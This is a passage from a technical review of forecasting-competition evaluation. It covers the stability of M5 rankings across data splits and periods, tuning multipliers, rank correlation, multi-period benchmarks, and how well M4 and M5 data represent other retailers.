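At level 12, forecasting with past quantiles by weekday gave an error only 17% higher than the best entry's, although this baseline ignores trends, prices and holidays. Kolassa called his baselines competitive with the top 50 at that level. On total sales, however, the weekday quantiles had more than six times the error of de Rezende and colleagues' entry. The more sophisticated distributions did no better than the past quantiles at any level, and Kolassa suspected that numerical problems caused their worst scores on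 the large totals. To his surprise, the organisers' ARIMA benchmark appeared to beat all his baselines even at level 12, although it used an unsuitable normal distribution. He suggested that following changes in sales over time may matter more than using a distribution designed for counts.

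## Checking whether a ranking repeats on other periods and samples

The M5 organisers scored every team on the same products over the same 28 days. The ranking might have been different for other products or another four weeks, even with the same error measure and weights. A company choosing a method for next year needs to know how much the ranking would change.

### Ranking the teams on two halves of the data

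Hewamalage and colleagues measured this with rank stability, the average correlation between the rankings that one scoring procedure gives on comparable datasets. Comparable datasets can be sales from other stores, or the same series in another period. The researchers had no second dataset from Walmart, so they made pairs of smaller ones from the M5 data:

1. Split the 30,490 product-store series into two halves of 15,245.
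2. Add up the series within each half to get the higher aggregation levels.
3. Rank the M5 teams on each half with the same error measure.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat this for 76 different splits and average the correlations.

They did this for the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 teams in the official ranking, because a rank correlation depends on how many methods it compares. A rank correlation also gives a swap between first and second place the same weight as a swap between 49th and 50th.

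| Error measure | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMSSE (official) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| MASE with dollar weights | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error with dollar weights | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| RMSSE | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| MASE | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| WAPE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
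| sMAPE | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The official measure's ranking of the top five teams on one half of the products poorly predicts its ranking of them on the other half. Rankings by WAPE, the weighted absolute percentage error, are much more repeatable. As in the previous section, the RMSSE, MASE, sMAPE and WAPE rows weight the 12 aggregation levels equally.

Hewamalage and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to series that count far more than others because they are totals or have large dollar sales. They write that dollar weights reduce the stability of every measure. Their results show this for the scaled and percentage measures, but for the top 10, 20 and 50 teams, the mean absolute error is slightly more stable with dollar weights than without them.

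The instability almost disappears if all 42,840 series count equally. With this weighting, RMSSE, MASE, sMAPE and WAPE all have a rank stability of 1.00 for the top five teams and at least 0.96 for the larger groups. But total sales then have almost no influence on the ranking. Stability doesn't show which ranking is better, since an alphabetical list of the teams would also be perfectly stable.

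On the official measure, stability is 0.93 at each of levels 10 to 12 and between 0.60 and 0.80 at levels 1 to 9. The combined score, at 0.56, is less stable than any single level. Rankings at the top and bottom of the hierarchy tend to differ, so a team's advantage at one end often offsets a disadvantage at the other. This probably leaves small differences between teams' combined scores, which a change of products can easily reverse.

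The figure of 0.29 may understate how reliable the official ranking is, because each half has only half of the products and a ranking based on all of them should be more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to correct for halving a test, would raise 0.29 to 0.45 and 0.56 to 0.72, if it applies to rankings. The choice of teams also works against the official measure. They are the top five on WRMSSE, so their WRMSSE scores are close together and easy to reorder, while their WAPE scores may be further apart.

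However, both halves come from the same ten stores and the same 28 days. A heatwave or a local festival would affect both, so the experiment can't show how well the ranking would hold for another retailer or another month.

### The first two weeks against the last two

Hewamalage and colleagues ranked the top 50 teams on days 1 to 14 of the test period and again on days 15 to 28, using all the series. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.14 on the official measure and no higher than 0.10 on any of the nine measures. They concluded that a ranking over 28 days is very unlikely to hold in other periods.

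The negative sign means little, because a correlation of −0.14 could easily arise by chance even with 50 unrelated teams. Selecting the top 50 also pushes the correlation down, because a team could qualify by doing very well in one fortnight and only moderately in the other. Some teams may also have changed places because their methods suit short horizons better, since the first fortnight tests forecasts one to 14 days ahead and the second 15 to 28.

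Differences between short and long horizons are a weaker explanation for the results by level. On the official measure, the correlation between the two fortnights was 0.74 at level 12, the product-store level, and 0.24 at level 1. If horizon differences were the main cause, the product-store rankings should have changed a lot as well.

### Magic numbers

On Kaggle's forums, M5 entrants debated "magic numbers", constants by which a team multiplies its forecasts to improve its score. Suppose a method forecasts total sales of 1,000,000 units over the 28 days and the stores sell 1,030,000. Multiplying every forecast by 1.03 makes the total exactly right, even if the method is crude. A single constant helps far less with forecasts for thousands of separate products, because some are too high and others too low.

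To see how easily tuning a single setting can change a ranking, Hewamalage and colleagues tried 500 evenly spaced multipliers between 0 and 2 for each team and kept the best. The official ranking changed much more on total sales (level 1) than on the product-store series (level 12). The ranking by mean absolute error followed the same pattern, with a correlation between the rankings before and after adjustment of 0.55 at level 1 and 0.91 at level 12.

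A researcher who tries many versions of a method on the published M5 data and reports the best one does something similar, and gains the most from this on the total-sales score.

A measure with stable rankings can still be tuned this way. At level 12, sMAPE has a rank stability of 1.00, yet every team's best multiplier is zero.

Two M5 prizewinners used multipliers based on information available at the time. Matthias Anderer used the N-BEATS adjustment described in the previous section. Alan Lahoud, who came fifth, adjusted his forecasts so that the average for each department in each store matched that of the previous 28 days. Makridakis and colleagues listed such adjustments among the new findings of M5. They thought the adjustments had possibly reduced bias, but wanted more research on their value.

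Ma and Fildes were less convinced. They found that N-BEATS did worse than a LightGBM model that added up its product forecasts, at all of levels 1 to 5 and in both the validation and test periods. On total sales in the test period, the N-BEATS error was 0.344 and the LightGBM error was 0.188. Adjusting good forecasts towards worse ones should normally make them less accurate, so Anderer's success may have been partly due to his judgment in choosing the multipliers, or to luck.

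### The same models in five periods

Ma and Fildes also carried out the most direct test of whether the M5 results repeat. They trained five models and scored each on five consecutive 28-day periods, of which the last two were the competition's own validation and test periods. The models were:

- the recursive LightGBM model from the previous section, which uses its own earlier forecasts as inputs
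- the non-recursive one, which does not
- a middle-level LightGBM model, which forecasts the 70 store-department series and divides each forecast among the products according to their share of sales in the previous four weeks
- a lasso model for each product-store series, with the forecasts added up to get totals (lasso is a form of regression that drops weak predictors)
- a lasso model for each of the 42,840 series, with an adjustment, known as optimal reconciliation, that makes the forecasts add up

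The first three models are global and the last two are local. Ma and Fildes also ran YeonJun Im's published code on the same periods. The table gives WRMSSE over all 12 levels, with the rank among the five models in brackets.

| Period in 2016 | Recursive | Non-recursive | Middle-level | Lasso, added up | Lasso, reconciled | Im's combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 28 February | 0.597 (2) | 0.680 (3) | 0.534 (1) | 0.852 (4) | 1.032 (5) | 0.617 |
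| 29 February to 27 March | 0.669 (2) | 0.683 (3) | 0.631 (1) | 0.706 (4) | 0.779 (5) | 0.632 |
| 28 March to 24 April | 0.658 (5) | 0.515 (2) | 0.509 (1) | 0.592 (3) | 0.594 (4) | 0.518 |
| 25 April to 22 May (validation) | 0.477 (1) | 0.652 (3) | 0.576 (2) | 0.661 (4) | 0.777 (5) | 0.634 |
| 23 May to 19 June (test) | 0.660 (3) | 0.510 (1) | 0.567 (2) | 0.669 (4) | 0.881 (5) | 0.518 |
| Mean | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.563 | 0.696 | 0.813 | 0.584 |
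| Standard deviation | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.160 | 0.060 |

The two simplest LightGBM models swapped ranks between the validation and test periods. The recursive model scored 0.477 in validation and 0.660 in the test, and the non-recursive model scored 0.652 and 0.510. Choosing by validation score would have selected the model that did worse in the test period.

The middle-level model never ranked lower than second and had the best average score, 0.563. It beat Im's combination in four of the five periods, once by only 0.001. It lost in the test period, the only one that counted toward the competition ranking, where its score of 0.567 would have put it in about 34th place.

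Im's strategy was still sensible. According to Makridakis and colleagues, he tested his models on the last four 28-day periods he had and looked at the mean and standard deviation of their errors. His recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable than his non-recursive ones, so he averaged the two kinds. In Ma and Fildes' rerun, the combination beat all six of its component models in two of the five periods, including the test period. One component, the recursive models trained per store and department, did slightly better than the combination over the five periods (a mean of 0.577 and a standard deviation of 0.029). It scored 0.548 in the test period, which would have earned 11th place.

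The fourth-place team, which used a version of the non-recursive model, reported scores of 0.630, 0.656, 0.509, 0.613 and 0.535 for the five periods. They were surprised to finish so high, because their method had done poorly in most of their own tests. Ma and Fildes called the final M5 ranking "somewhat of a lottery".

### Calculating the rank correlation

When there are no ties, the correlation between two rankings of *K* methods is

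$$S = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. In the order of the table's columns, the ranks of the five models are 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 in the test period and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 in the validation period. The differences are 2, −2, 0, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 8. The correlation is therefore 1 − 48 / 120 = 0.6.

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.6, although a different method came first in each. All of the agreement comes from the two lasso models, which ranked fourth and fifth both times. The order of the three LightGBM models is reversed, so the correlation among them is −1. Adding weak methods to a comparison can therefore easily make its ranking look stable. With only five methods, two random rankings also have a correlation of 0.6 or more about 17.5% of the time.

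The ranks in the table are calculated from the scores because some of the ranks printed in the paper are wrong. For the period from 28 March to 24 April, the recursive model is printed as third, although its score of 0.658 is the worst of the five, and both lasso models are printed one place too low. The printed ranks have a correlation of 0.7 with the ranks for the validation period, but the correct ranks have a correlation of 0. Two of the paper's rankings for single levels contain similar mistakes.

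The rank stability of this experiment over time is the average of this calculation across all ten pairs of periods. It is 0.62 for the overall score, but 0.18 for total sales and 0.96 for the product-store series. Hewamalage and colleagues found the same contrast between levels using different methods and a different way of dividing the data.

### Why scores on totals change from month to month

Accurate product forecasts can give a poor total if their errors tend to go in the same direction, because the errors then add up instead of cancelling out. Ma and Fildes found that this tendency changes in strength over time. In the validation period, the recursive model's errors on different products were less correlated than those of the other two LightGBM models, and it forecast total sales best. In the test period, its errors were the most correlated at some aggregation levels, and its error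 on total sales rose from 0.213 to 0.537.

With thousands of products, tiny correlations are enough. If *N* products all have errors of typical size σ, and the average correlation between two products' errors is ρ, the typical error on their total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{N\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

If the forecast errors of the 30,490 product-store series have an average correlation of 0.0001, the error on the total is twice as large as it would be with uncorrelated errors. With an average correlation of 0.001, it is 5.6 times as large. Neither correlation would change the product-store scores.

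Ma and Fildes suggest that events affecting a whole store or region, such as extreme weather, change the correlations between forecast errors from one period to the next. The middle-level model adds up only 70 forecasts, and its errors had the lowest correlations over all five periods. But it loses some detail about individual products, and at level 12 the recursive model was more accurate in every period, by at most 0.03.

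Combining the middle-level and recursive models worked slightly better than using either alone. Ma and Fildes took the middle-level model's forecasts for levels 1 to 9 and the recursive model's for levels 10 to 12, and reconciled them so that they added up. The combination's mean score over the five periods was 0.556.

### Conclusions about families of methods

Hewamalage and colleagues believe that broad conclusions from M5, such as the effectiveness of decision trees for this kind of data, probably still hold even though the order of the teams is unreliable. They did not test this, but Ma and Fildes' scores mostly support it. At the product-store level, all three LightGBM models beat both lasso models in all five periods. On the overall score, the middle-level and non-recursive models also beat both lasso models every time, but the recursive model lost to both in the third period.

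These experiments don't include ES_bu, the benchmark that 92.5% of the M5 teams failed to beat. The top five teams beat it by more than 20%, much more than the gaps between the leading teams, so their advantage over it is more likely to repeat. But a single test period isn't enough to tell how much that advantage would vary. A safe reading of M5 is that carefully built LightGBM models forecast these sales better than the older methods, and that Anderer could easily have finished ahead of Im, who led him by 1.5%.

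### Several test periods instead of one

M1, M3, M4 and M5 each scored entrants on a single test period, as *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) points out. This matters less in M3 and M4. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that their series are not aligned in time, so one test period may be sufficient. The M5 series all end on the same day, so they show only how the methods performed in one May and June, however many products they cover.

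M6, which asked teams to predict the relative returns of 50 stocks and 50 investment funds, was the first competition in the series to score entrants over many periods. Teams could submit new forecasts every four weeks for 12 rounds, starting in March 2022. Of the 163 teams that took part from the beginning, 38 had a better average score than a benchmark that gave every outcome the same probability. Only three beat it in all 12 rounds. If each team had a 50% chance of beating the benchmark in each round, the expected number beating it in all 12 would be 0.04, so luck is an unlikely explanation for those three, which a single round could not have shown.

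Twelve rounds also demanded a lot of work from the entrants. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted new forecasts every time, and the organisers carried forward old forecasts for the rest.

Researchers can use rolling test periods, in which they train a method on the data up to some date, forecast the next stretch, then move the date forward and repeat. The training data can grow each time (an expanding window) or stay the same length by dropping the oldest values (a rolling window). *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends the expanding window for short series. It also distinguishes between refitting the model at each date and giving the already fitted model the new data, which is common with machine-learning models that take long to train. A comparison should state which was done for each method.

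With M5, thirteen test periods of 28 days would cover almost a full year, including Thanksgiving and Christmas. The researcher has to recalculate the WRMSSE weights and the RMSSE scales for each period from the data before it. M4 allows fewer test periods because its shortest yearly series have 13 training observations and a horizon of six years. Moving the test period back once leaves seven training observations, and moving it back twice leaves one.

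Current benchmarks differ widely in how many test periods they use. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, uses up to 20 test periods for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for those with 10 to 2,000 series, and only one for larger datasets. This saves computing time, but it gives a dataset as large as M5 a single period, even though M5's many series did not make its ranking repeat over time. *QuitoBench* uses hundreds of test periods per series, sometimes more than a thousand, so its scores depend much less on where a test period happens to end. These periods overlap heavily, however, so a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand separate ones.

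### Reporting the spread and the ties

A mean over several periods can hide a ranking that changes from one period to the next, so a comparison should also report the spread. The standard deviations in the table above are a start, but they partly reflect that some periods are harder than others for every method, which doesn't affect the ranking. The variation in the difference between two methods is more relevant.

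Over the five periods, the middle-level model's score minus Im's was −0.083, −0.001, −0.009, −0.058 and 0.049. The mean difference is −0.020, in favour of the middle-level model, and its standard error (the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number) is 0.023. With five periods, a mean difference needs to be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, so this one is not significant. The middle-level model stays ahead whichever period is left out, but its lead shrinks to 0.005 without February.

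With more test dates, a researcher can redraw the dates at random many times and count how often each method wins. *Learning to forecast* (2022) did this 10,000 times for a contest in which 21 forecasters predicted the German stock index DAX, temperature and wind. The contest's winner also won most often in the simulations. Either that forecaster or one other came first in more than 80% of them, and ten of the 21 never won. These counts are much more informative than a ranking because they separate the two main contenders from the rest.

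Resampling also works across datasets. *fev-bench* redraws its tasks 1,000 times and puts a 95% interval around the share of tasks on which one model beats another. These intervals show whether a result depends on the choice of tasks, but not whether it would hold in another period. Ebrahim and colleagues similarly resampled their simulated series. Google's TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method in 16 of their 36 scenarios, but the interval around that count ran from 13 to 20, and they drew no conclusion from the count.

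Two methods should count as tied if the interval around their difference includes zero, meaning that these data don't show which is better. The rest of the ranking can still hold. The middle-level model beat the added-up lasso model by at least 0.075 in every period, so those two are not tied. The recursive and non-recursive LightGBM models are tied, because their means are only 0.004 apart and the differences between them are as large as 0.175 in either direction. The methods that finished first and fourth in M5 are also tied, because Im's average over the five periods is only 0.005 better than the fourth-place team's, with a standard error of 0.008.

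## How far the competition data resemble other data

A simple local method won M3, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won M4, and LightGBM won M5. Entries that relied on machine learning alone did badly in M4. The data, the error measure, the entrants and the available software all changed between competitions, so three results are not enough to tell which change mattered, or to conclude that machine learning overtook statistical methods around 2019. A company needs to know which change mattered because its own series may resemble M4's, M5's or neither.

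The labels "statistical" and "machine learning" also make the change between M4 and M5 look sharper than it was. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, report an objection by Tim Januschowski and colleagues that these are not clear categories. The top two M4 entries used both kinds of technique. The distinction between local methods, which fit each series separately, and global methods, which learn from many series, is clearer. By that standard the change had already come in M4, whose two best entries were global, as was M5's winner.

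### Possible causes

M4 used much the same kind of data as M3, whereas M5 differed from M4 in almost every respect. Global methods probably gained between M3 and M4 from the much larger number of series and from 18 years of progress in software.

Unlike most M4 series, the M5 series all cover the same days at one company, so a holiday affects thousands of them at once. Makridakis and colleagues think this made it much easier to learn across series. That can't fully explain the benefit of learning across series, because the top two M4 entries also gained from it, with series that were mostly unrelated.

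M5 entrants had data on prices and special events, which M4 entrants lacked. Two of the organisers' benchmarks give a rough idea of how much such data helped. ES_td is a top-down version of exponential smoothing that uses only past sales, and ESX adds special events and promotions to it. ESX's error was 5.7% lower overall. It was 25.5% lower on total sales, 2.7% lower at level 9 and almost the same at levels 10 to 12. Adding these variables to an old method like exponential smoothing closed only about a fifth of the gap in error between ES_td and the winner, YeonJun Im. ES_bu, which used no outside information, did slightly better than ESX.

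Tree models can probably make better use of calendar and price variables, because they can learn, for example, that a price cut has more effect before a holiday. Matthias Anderer's LightGBM models, which finished second in the M5, used only calendar and price data as inputs, not past sales, although the N-BEATS network he used for his adjustments did learn from past sales.

Daily data alone did not favour machine learning. The top two M4 entries did comparatively worse on the daily and weekly series, although many of those series are long and give a model more to learn from. Zeros do not fully explain Im's lead over ES_bu in M5 either, because the lead was small on the product-store series, which have the most zeros, and large on total sales, which almost never fall to zero. The official error measure magnified the lead by giving most of its weight to large totals.

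M4 had 49 competitors, while M5 recruited 5,507 teams through Kaggle. Makridakis and colleagues describe LightGBM as the standard choice in Kaggle's recent forecasting contests, and the code that M5 entrants shared there focused on it. If most teams used LightGBM, it would take most of the top places even if another method were equally good. The number of teams that used it is unknown, because the organisers obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods.

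A competition with more entrants also produces a more extreme winning score. If the scores of equally skilled entrants followed a normal distribution, the best of 49 would on average be 2.2 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 5,507 would be 3.7 better.

XGBoost, the first widely successful program for boosted trees, came out in 2014 and LightGBM in 2017, so no M3 entrant could have used either. The M4 runner-up used XGBoost, but only to weight the forecasts it combined.

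### Six other contests on Kaggle

Other contests can help separate these causes. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reviews six that ran on the same platform, Kaggle, with different data. Bojer and Meldgaard finished the manuscript in June 2020, before the M5 results came out.

| Contest | What entrants forecast | Series | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales (2014) | Weekly sales by store and department | 3,331 | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and simple averages, after removing noise |
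| Walmart Stormy Weather (2015) | Daily unit sales by product and store around storms | 255 | A smooth curve plus linear regression |
| Rossmann (2015) | Daily sales by store | 1,115 | XGBoost |
| Wikipedia (2017) | Daily page views | About 145,000 | Recurrent neural networks |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | Daily unit sales by product and store | About 210,000 | LightGBM and neural networks |
| Recruit Restaurant (2018) | Daily visitors by restaurant | 821 | LightGBM, XGBoost and neural networks |

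Statistical methods won the first two contests, and machine learning won the other four. Both early contests used Walmart's data, so the retailer does not explain why LightGBM won in 2020. One explanation is the software, since XGBoost did not exist at the time of the first contest and was new at the second. Bojer and Meldgaard say it is impossible to know whether statistical methods would win those contests today.

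They also point to the data. The 2014 contest used department totals with few zeros, and the extra variables, such as fuel prices and unemployment, hardly helped. The third-placed entrant averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year, after aligning the holidays and adjusting for growth and warm days, and was only 4% worse than the winner. The 2015 storm contest had few series, and entrants filled gaps in a record while able to see later values, which suits a method that draws a smooth curve through the data.

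Machine learning's lead over traditional methods varied widely in the later contests. In the contest for Rossmann, a drugstore chain, the best entry built on traditional forecasts came 26th, and the winner beat it by 11%. In the Wikipedia contest, an entry using moving medians and Kalman filters, a classical way of tracking a changing level, came eighth, about 6% behind the winner. In the restaurant contest, a Kalman filter came 33rd but was only 2.4% behind the winner.

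Information known in advance, such as promotions, holidays and restaurant reservations, helped most. Weather and economic variables added little, even though entrants had the actual values rather than forecasts.

All six winners combined several models and learned across series, as the M4 and M5 winners did, so this is the finding most likely to hold on other data. Boosted trees have also done well outside retail, and *Forecasting with trees* mentions several top-ten places in the Global Energy Forecasting competitions.

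Bojer and Meldgaard concluded that machine learning does best on detailed series with zeros and useful outside information. M5 was a fair test of this conclusion because it had such data, and machine learning won. The role of the zeros remains doubtful, however. More than 98% of the Rossmann series, which are the sales of whole shops, contained some zeros because Bojer and Meldgaard had entered zeros for missing days, such as those when a shop was closed.

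### Measuring how alike two datasets are

To compare datasets, researchers calculate the same features for every series, such as how strong its trend is, and look at where the series of each dataset fall. Bojer and Meldgaard used five:

- spectral entropy, which is high if the variation is spread evenly over slow and fast cycles, as in random noise, and low for a smooth trend
- strength of trend
- strength of seasonality
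- first-order autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the one before
- the power transformation that makes the size of the fluctuations most even over time

To calculate the strength of the trend, a program splits the series into a trend *T*, a seasonal pattern *S* and a remainder *R*. Then

$$\text{strength of trend} = 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(T+R)}$$

with negative results set to zero. If the remainder has a variance of 4 and the trend and remainder together have a variance of 100, the strength is 0.96. The strength of seasonality uses *S* in place of *T*. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then compresses the features into two numbers, so that each series becomes a point on a map.

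In *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020) used M4 as a stand-in for the real world and compared older benchmark datasets with it. They concluded that many popular benchmarks may deviate from reality. The study could not test whether M4 was representative, so a benchmark that differed from M4 would look unrepresentative even if M4 were the one that deviated from reality. Three of the paper's four authors had organised M4.

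Bojer and Meldgaard found that the M3 and M4 series cover a wide range of characteristics, but most have strong trends and high autocorrelation. The Kaggle series have higher entropy, and some from the Favorita contest have characteristics that M4 does not cover. The M4 organisers excluded series with zeros or missing values, and few M4 series are daily or weekly, whereas all six Kaggle contests used only daily or weekly data.

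Fry and Brundage (2019), practitioners at Google, which hosted the Wikipedia contest, made a similar comparison in *The M4 forecasting competition*. They found that the Wikipedia series had much higher entropy than the M4 series, and suggested that this could explain why time series methods did better in M4 and machine learning did better in the Wikipedia contest. They also thought that pure machine learning may have done badly in M4 because entrants had only the series to work with.

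Google's forecasting problems differ from M4 in other ways. Its data are mostly daily, hourly or more frequent, its series often belong to hierarchies, and some have almost no history. When Fry and Brundage plan computing capacity, a good forecast of the highest likely demand is often more useful than a good point forecast. According to Bojer and Meldgaard, the team behind the Forecast Pro software, which had the best weekly forecasts in M4, said that many of the weekly series were unlike those it usually sees in business.

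M4's daily series are the least convincing part of the data. *FFORMPP* (2019), which predicts from a series' features how well different methods will forecast it, found them clustered in a single spot on its map and blamed the quality of the data. Robert Fildes also questioned the integrity of their sources. He gave an example in Fildes (2020), *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, comparing automatic exponential smoothing on M4's daily micro series and on a retail dataset that he had studied with Shaohui Ma:

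| | M4 daily micro series | Retail dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 1,476 | 2,000 |
| sMAPE | 1.665% | 11.1% |
| Improvement over Seasonal Naive | 15% | 27% |

The error is almost seven times as large on the retail data as on M4, and the gain over Seasonal Naive is nearly twice as large. A retailer relying on the M4 results would therefore underestimate both its forecast error and the benefit of a better method. But ARIMA was the most accurate of three standard methods on both datasets (the others were exponential smoothing and Theta), so the best method can be the same even when the errors are very different.

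### M5 and other retailers

Forecasters often classify retail sales series by the average interval between periods with sales and the squared coefficient of variation of the amounts sold in those periods (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The usual cut-offs are 1.32 for the interval and 0.49 for the variation. A series is smooth if both numbers are low, erratic if only the variation is high, intermittent if only the interval is high, and lumpy if both are high.

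For example, a product that sells 1, 2, 3 and 4 units on four of ten days has an interval of 10 / 4 = 2.5. The amounts have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, so their variation is 1.25 / 2.5² = 0.2, and the series is intermittent. If the four amounts were 1, 1, 1 and 7, the variation would be 1.08 and the series would be lumpy.

Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, classified the M5 product-store series and those of Corporación Favorita, a retailer with 54 stores in Ecuador, and of a Greek supermarket chain with 227 stores. The Greek data run from April 2018 to May 2020 and include the first COVID-19 lockdown.

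| Dataset | Series | Smooth | Erratic | Intermittent | Lumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 (Walmart) | 30,490 | 6.8% | 2.9% | 73.4% | 17.0% |
| Greek chain | 7,248 | 10.6% | 18.1% | 29.6% | 41.8% |
| Corporación Favorita | 174,654 | 23.1% | 20.7% | 25.4% | 30.9% |

M4 is very different from the other datasets. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) puts the share of erratic series in M4 at 18%. M4 has no zeros, so the other 82% must be smooth.

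Theodorou and colleagues used far more features than earlier studies. They calculated 836 for each series at each of three frequencies (daily, weekly and monthly sales), or 2,508 in total. They dropped features that did not differ between M5's states, stores and product groups, features that had little bearing on the forecasts of seven methods, and near-duplicates, which left 42. They used these to place all the series on a map, divided it into 900 squares, and checked which squares each retailer's series occupied.

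The M5 series covered almost the whole map. Only 2.48% of Favorita's series and 0.37% of the Greek chain's lay in squares without any M5 series, while 14.7% of the M5 series lay in squares without any from the Greek chain, whose dataset is much smaller. A second map, based on simpler features, gave similar results. Theodorou and colleagues concluded that the differences are small and that the M5 findings can be relevant to various retailers.

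That conclusion is too generous for a reader who wants to apply the M5 ranking to other retailers. A square counts as covered if it contains a single M5 series, so the result shows that M5 contains series like those of other retailers, but not that the proportions are similar, and the shares in the table are very different. The choice of features is another weakness, because a property that hardly varies within Walmart, such as the response to promotions, could have been dropped before the comparison. The authors, who include three M5 organisers, also note that they compared only sales, not the accompanying information, and that online shops or sellers of medicines or electronics may have different patterns.

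There is some direct evidence that the M5 result holds elsewhere. Makridakis and colleagues cite an earlier study that used most of the M5 benchmarks to forecast daily product sales at a large Greek retailer. In that study, some machine-learning methods were more accurate and less biased than Croston's method and its variants, especially when they learned across series.

### What is unusual about Walmart

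Kolassa, who works at the software company SAP, argued that Walmart is not a typical retailer because its prices are low every day and it runs few promotions. Exponential smoothing does well when sales follow their usual pattern, which would explain ES_bu's strength. Most retailers rely on promotions, which affect both the average and the variability of sales. Promotions can also be complicated. For example, one might offer a discount on three units of a product and enter customers in a prize draw if they also buy two units of another.

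The Kaggle contests fit this explanation. In the Rossmann and Favorita contests, which included promotions among the inputs, the better of Naive and Seasonal Naive had an error more than twice the winner's. In the other four, including both Walmart contests, that error was 36% to 42% higher than the winner's. In M5, Seasonal Naive's error was 63% higher than Im's. The contests used different error measures, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the M5 results may understate how much a retailer with frequent promotions could gain from a model that uses promotion data.

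M5 also covers only a tiny fraction of Walmart's product-store combinations. According to *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), the company sells about 200,000 products in more than 10,000 stores, which makes about two billion combinations. M5 includes 30,490, or about one in 66,000. Im trained 22 models for each of M5's ten stores, so the same design would need at least 220,000 models for the whole company.

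Another difficulty affects most sales data. M5 records what Walmart sold, not what customers wanted to buy, and it has no stock records. A zero can mean that nobody wanted the product or that the shelf was empty. Suppose customers want five units every day, but the shelf is empty on two days out of ten:

| Forecast for every day | Mean squared error against sales | Units short on a normal day |
|---|---|---|
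| 5 (true demand) | 5 | 0 |
| 4 (average sales) | 4 | 1 |

The forecast of 4 has the better score, but a shop that stocked only four units would run out every day.

Contests can help forecasters tell stockouts from low demand by providing stock data. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the winning entry in an inventory contest that scored entries on the cost of their orders over six rounds. The entry's inputs accounted for out-of-stock periods, so the model did not treat them as periods without demand. Like the M5 winners, it was a global model built from boosted trees, so this approach also won in a contest with a different goal.

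Lokad, a supply-chain software company that took part in M5, listed stock-outs, changing product ranges, products that take sales from each other, and unreliable delivery times among the practical problems that the competition left out. It judged that a 5% improvement in the measure for quantile forecasts would be almost unnoticeable in dollars, even at a company like Walmart. Lokad sells software for these problems, and it based the judgment on experience, not on a published test.

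Pack sizes support Lokad's view. Kolassa had shown that a shop that orders in packs often places the same order whichever forecast it uses. His simple methods also forecast 97.5% quantiles for M5, the levels that daily sales should exceed on only one day in 40. Depending on the method, 88% to 97% of these quantiles were at most 12 units, the most common pack size at the European retailer he worked with. Kolassa had no data on Walmart's own pack sizes, but a pack of 12 would cover even a very good day for most products. He thought accuracy does matter for promotions, when products sell in much larger quantities.

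Seaman and Bowman (2022), writing from inside the company in *Applicability of the M5 to Forecasting at Walmart*, are more favourable. They write that M5 "closely parallels" the difficulties of industrial forecasting and that its ideas will move the field forward. This supports the claim that M5 posed a realistic problem, with real prices, periods with no sales, and a hierarchy of products and stores. It is consistent with Kolassa's point that other retailers have different problems.

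### Comparing a company's own series with the benchmark

Before relying on a result from M4 or M5, a company should check how often it records data, how far ahead it forecasts, how long its series are, and whether it needs forecasts for products or for totals. It should also list what it will know in advance, such as prices and promotions. If its series are hourly, or if a third of its products are new each year, neither competition is a good guide.

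An organization can compare its own series with a sample from the benchmark by calculating the features of both with the same program and settings. The settings matter because M4 officially treats daily and weekly series as having no seasonal cycle, and a program that follows this convention can't measure their seasonality. Bojer and Meldgaard instead used cycles of seven days for daily series and 52 weeks for weekly series.

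The company should then compare the proportions of each type of series, because a method's average score depends on them. Suppose every series counts equally and a baseline has the same average error on all types. If a new method's error is 5% lower than the baseline's on intermittent series but 10% higher on all other types, its average error is lower than the baseline's only when more than two thirds of the series are intermittent.

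| Mix of series | Share intermittent | New method's error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| M5 product-store series | 73.4% | 0.734 × 0.95 + 0.266 × 1.10 = 0.99 |
| Corporación Favorita | 25.4% | 0.254 × 0.95 + 0.746 × 1.10 = 1.06 |

The new method would beat the baseline by 1% on M5 and lose to it by 6% at Favorita, although it performs equally well on each type of series in both datasets. If a researcher has published the forecasts, the company can score each type separately and average the results, weighting each type by its share of the company's own series.

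Running Seasonal Naive and exponential smoothing on both datasets, as Fildes did, is a quick way to check how similar they are. If exponential smoothing improves on Seasonal Naive much more on one dataset than on the other, the datasets differ in a way that affects forecasting, even if their feature maps look similar.

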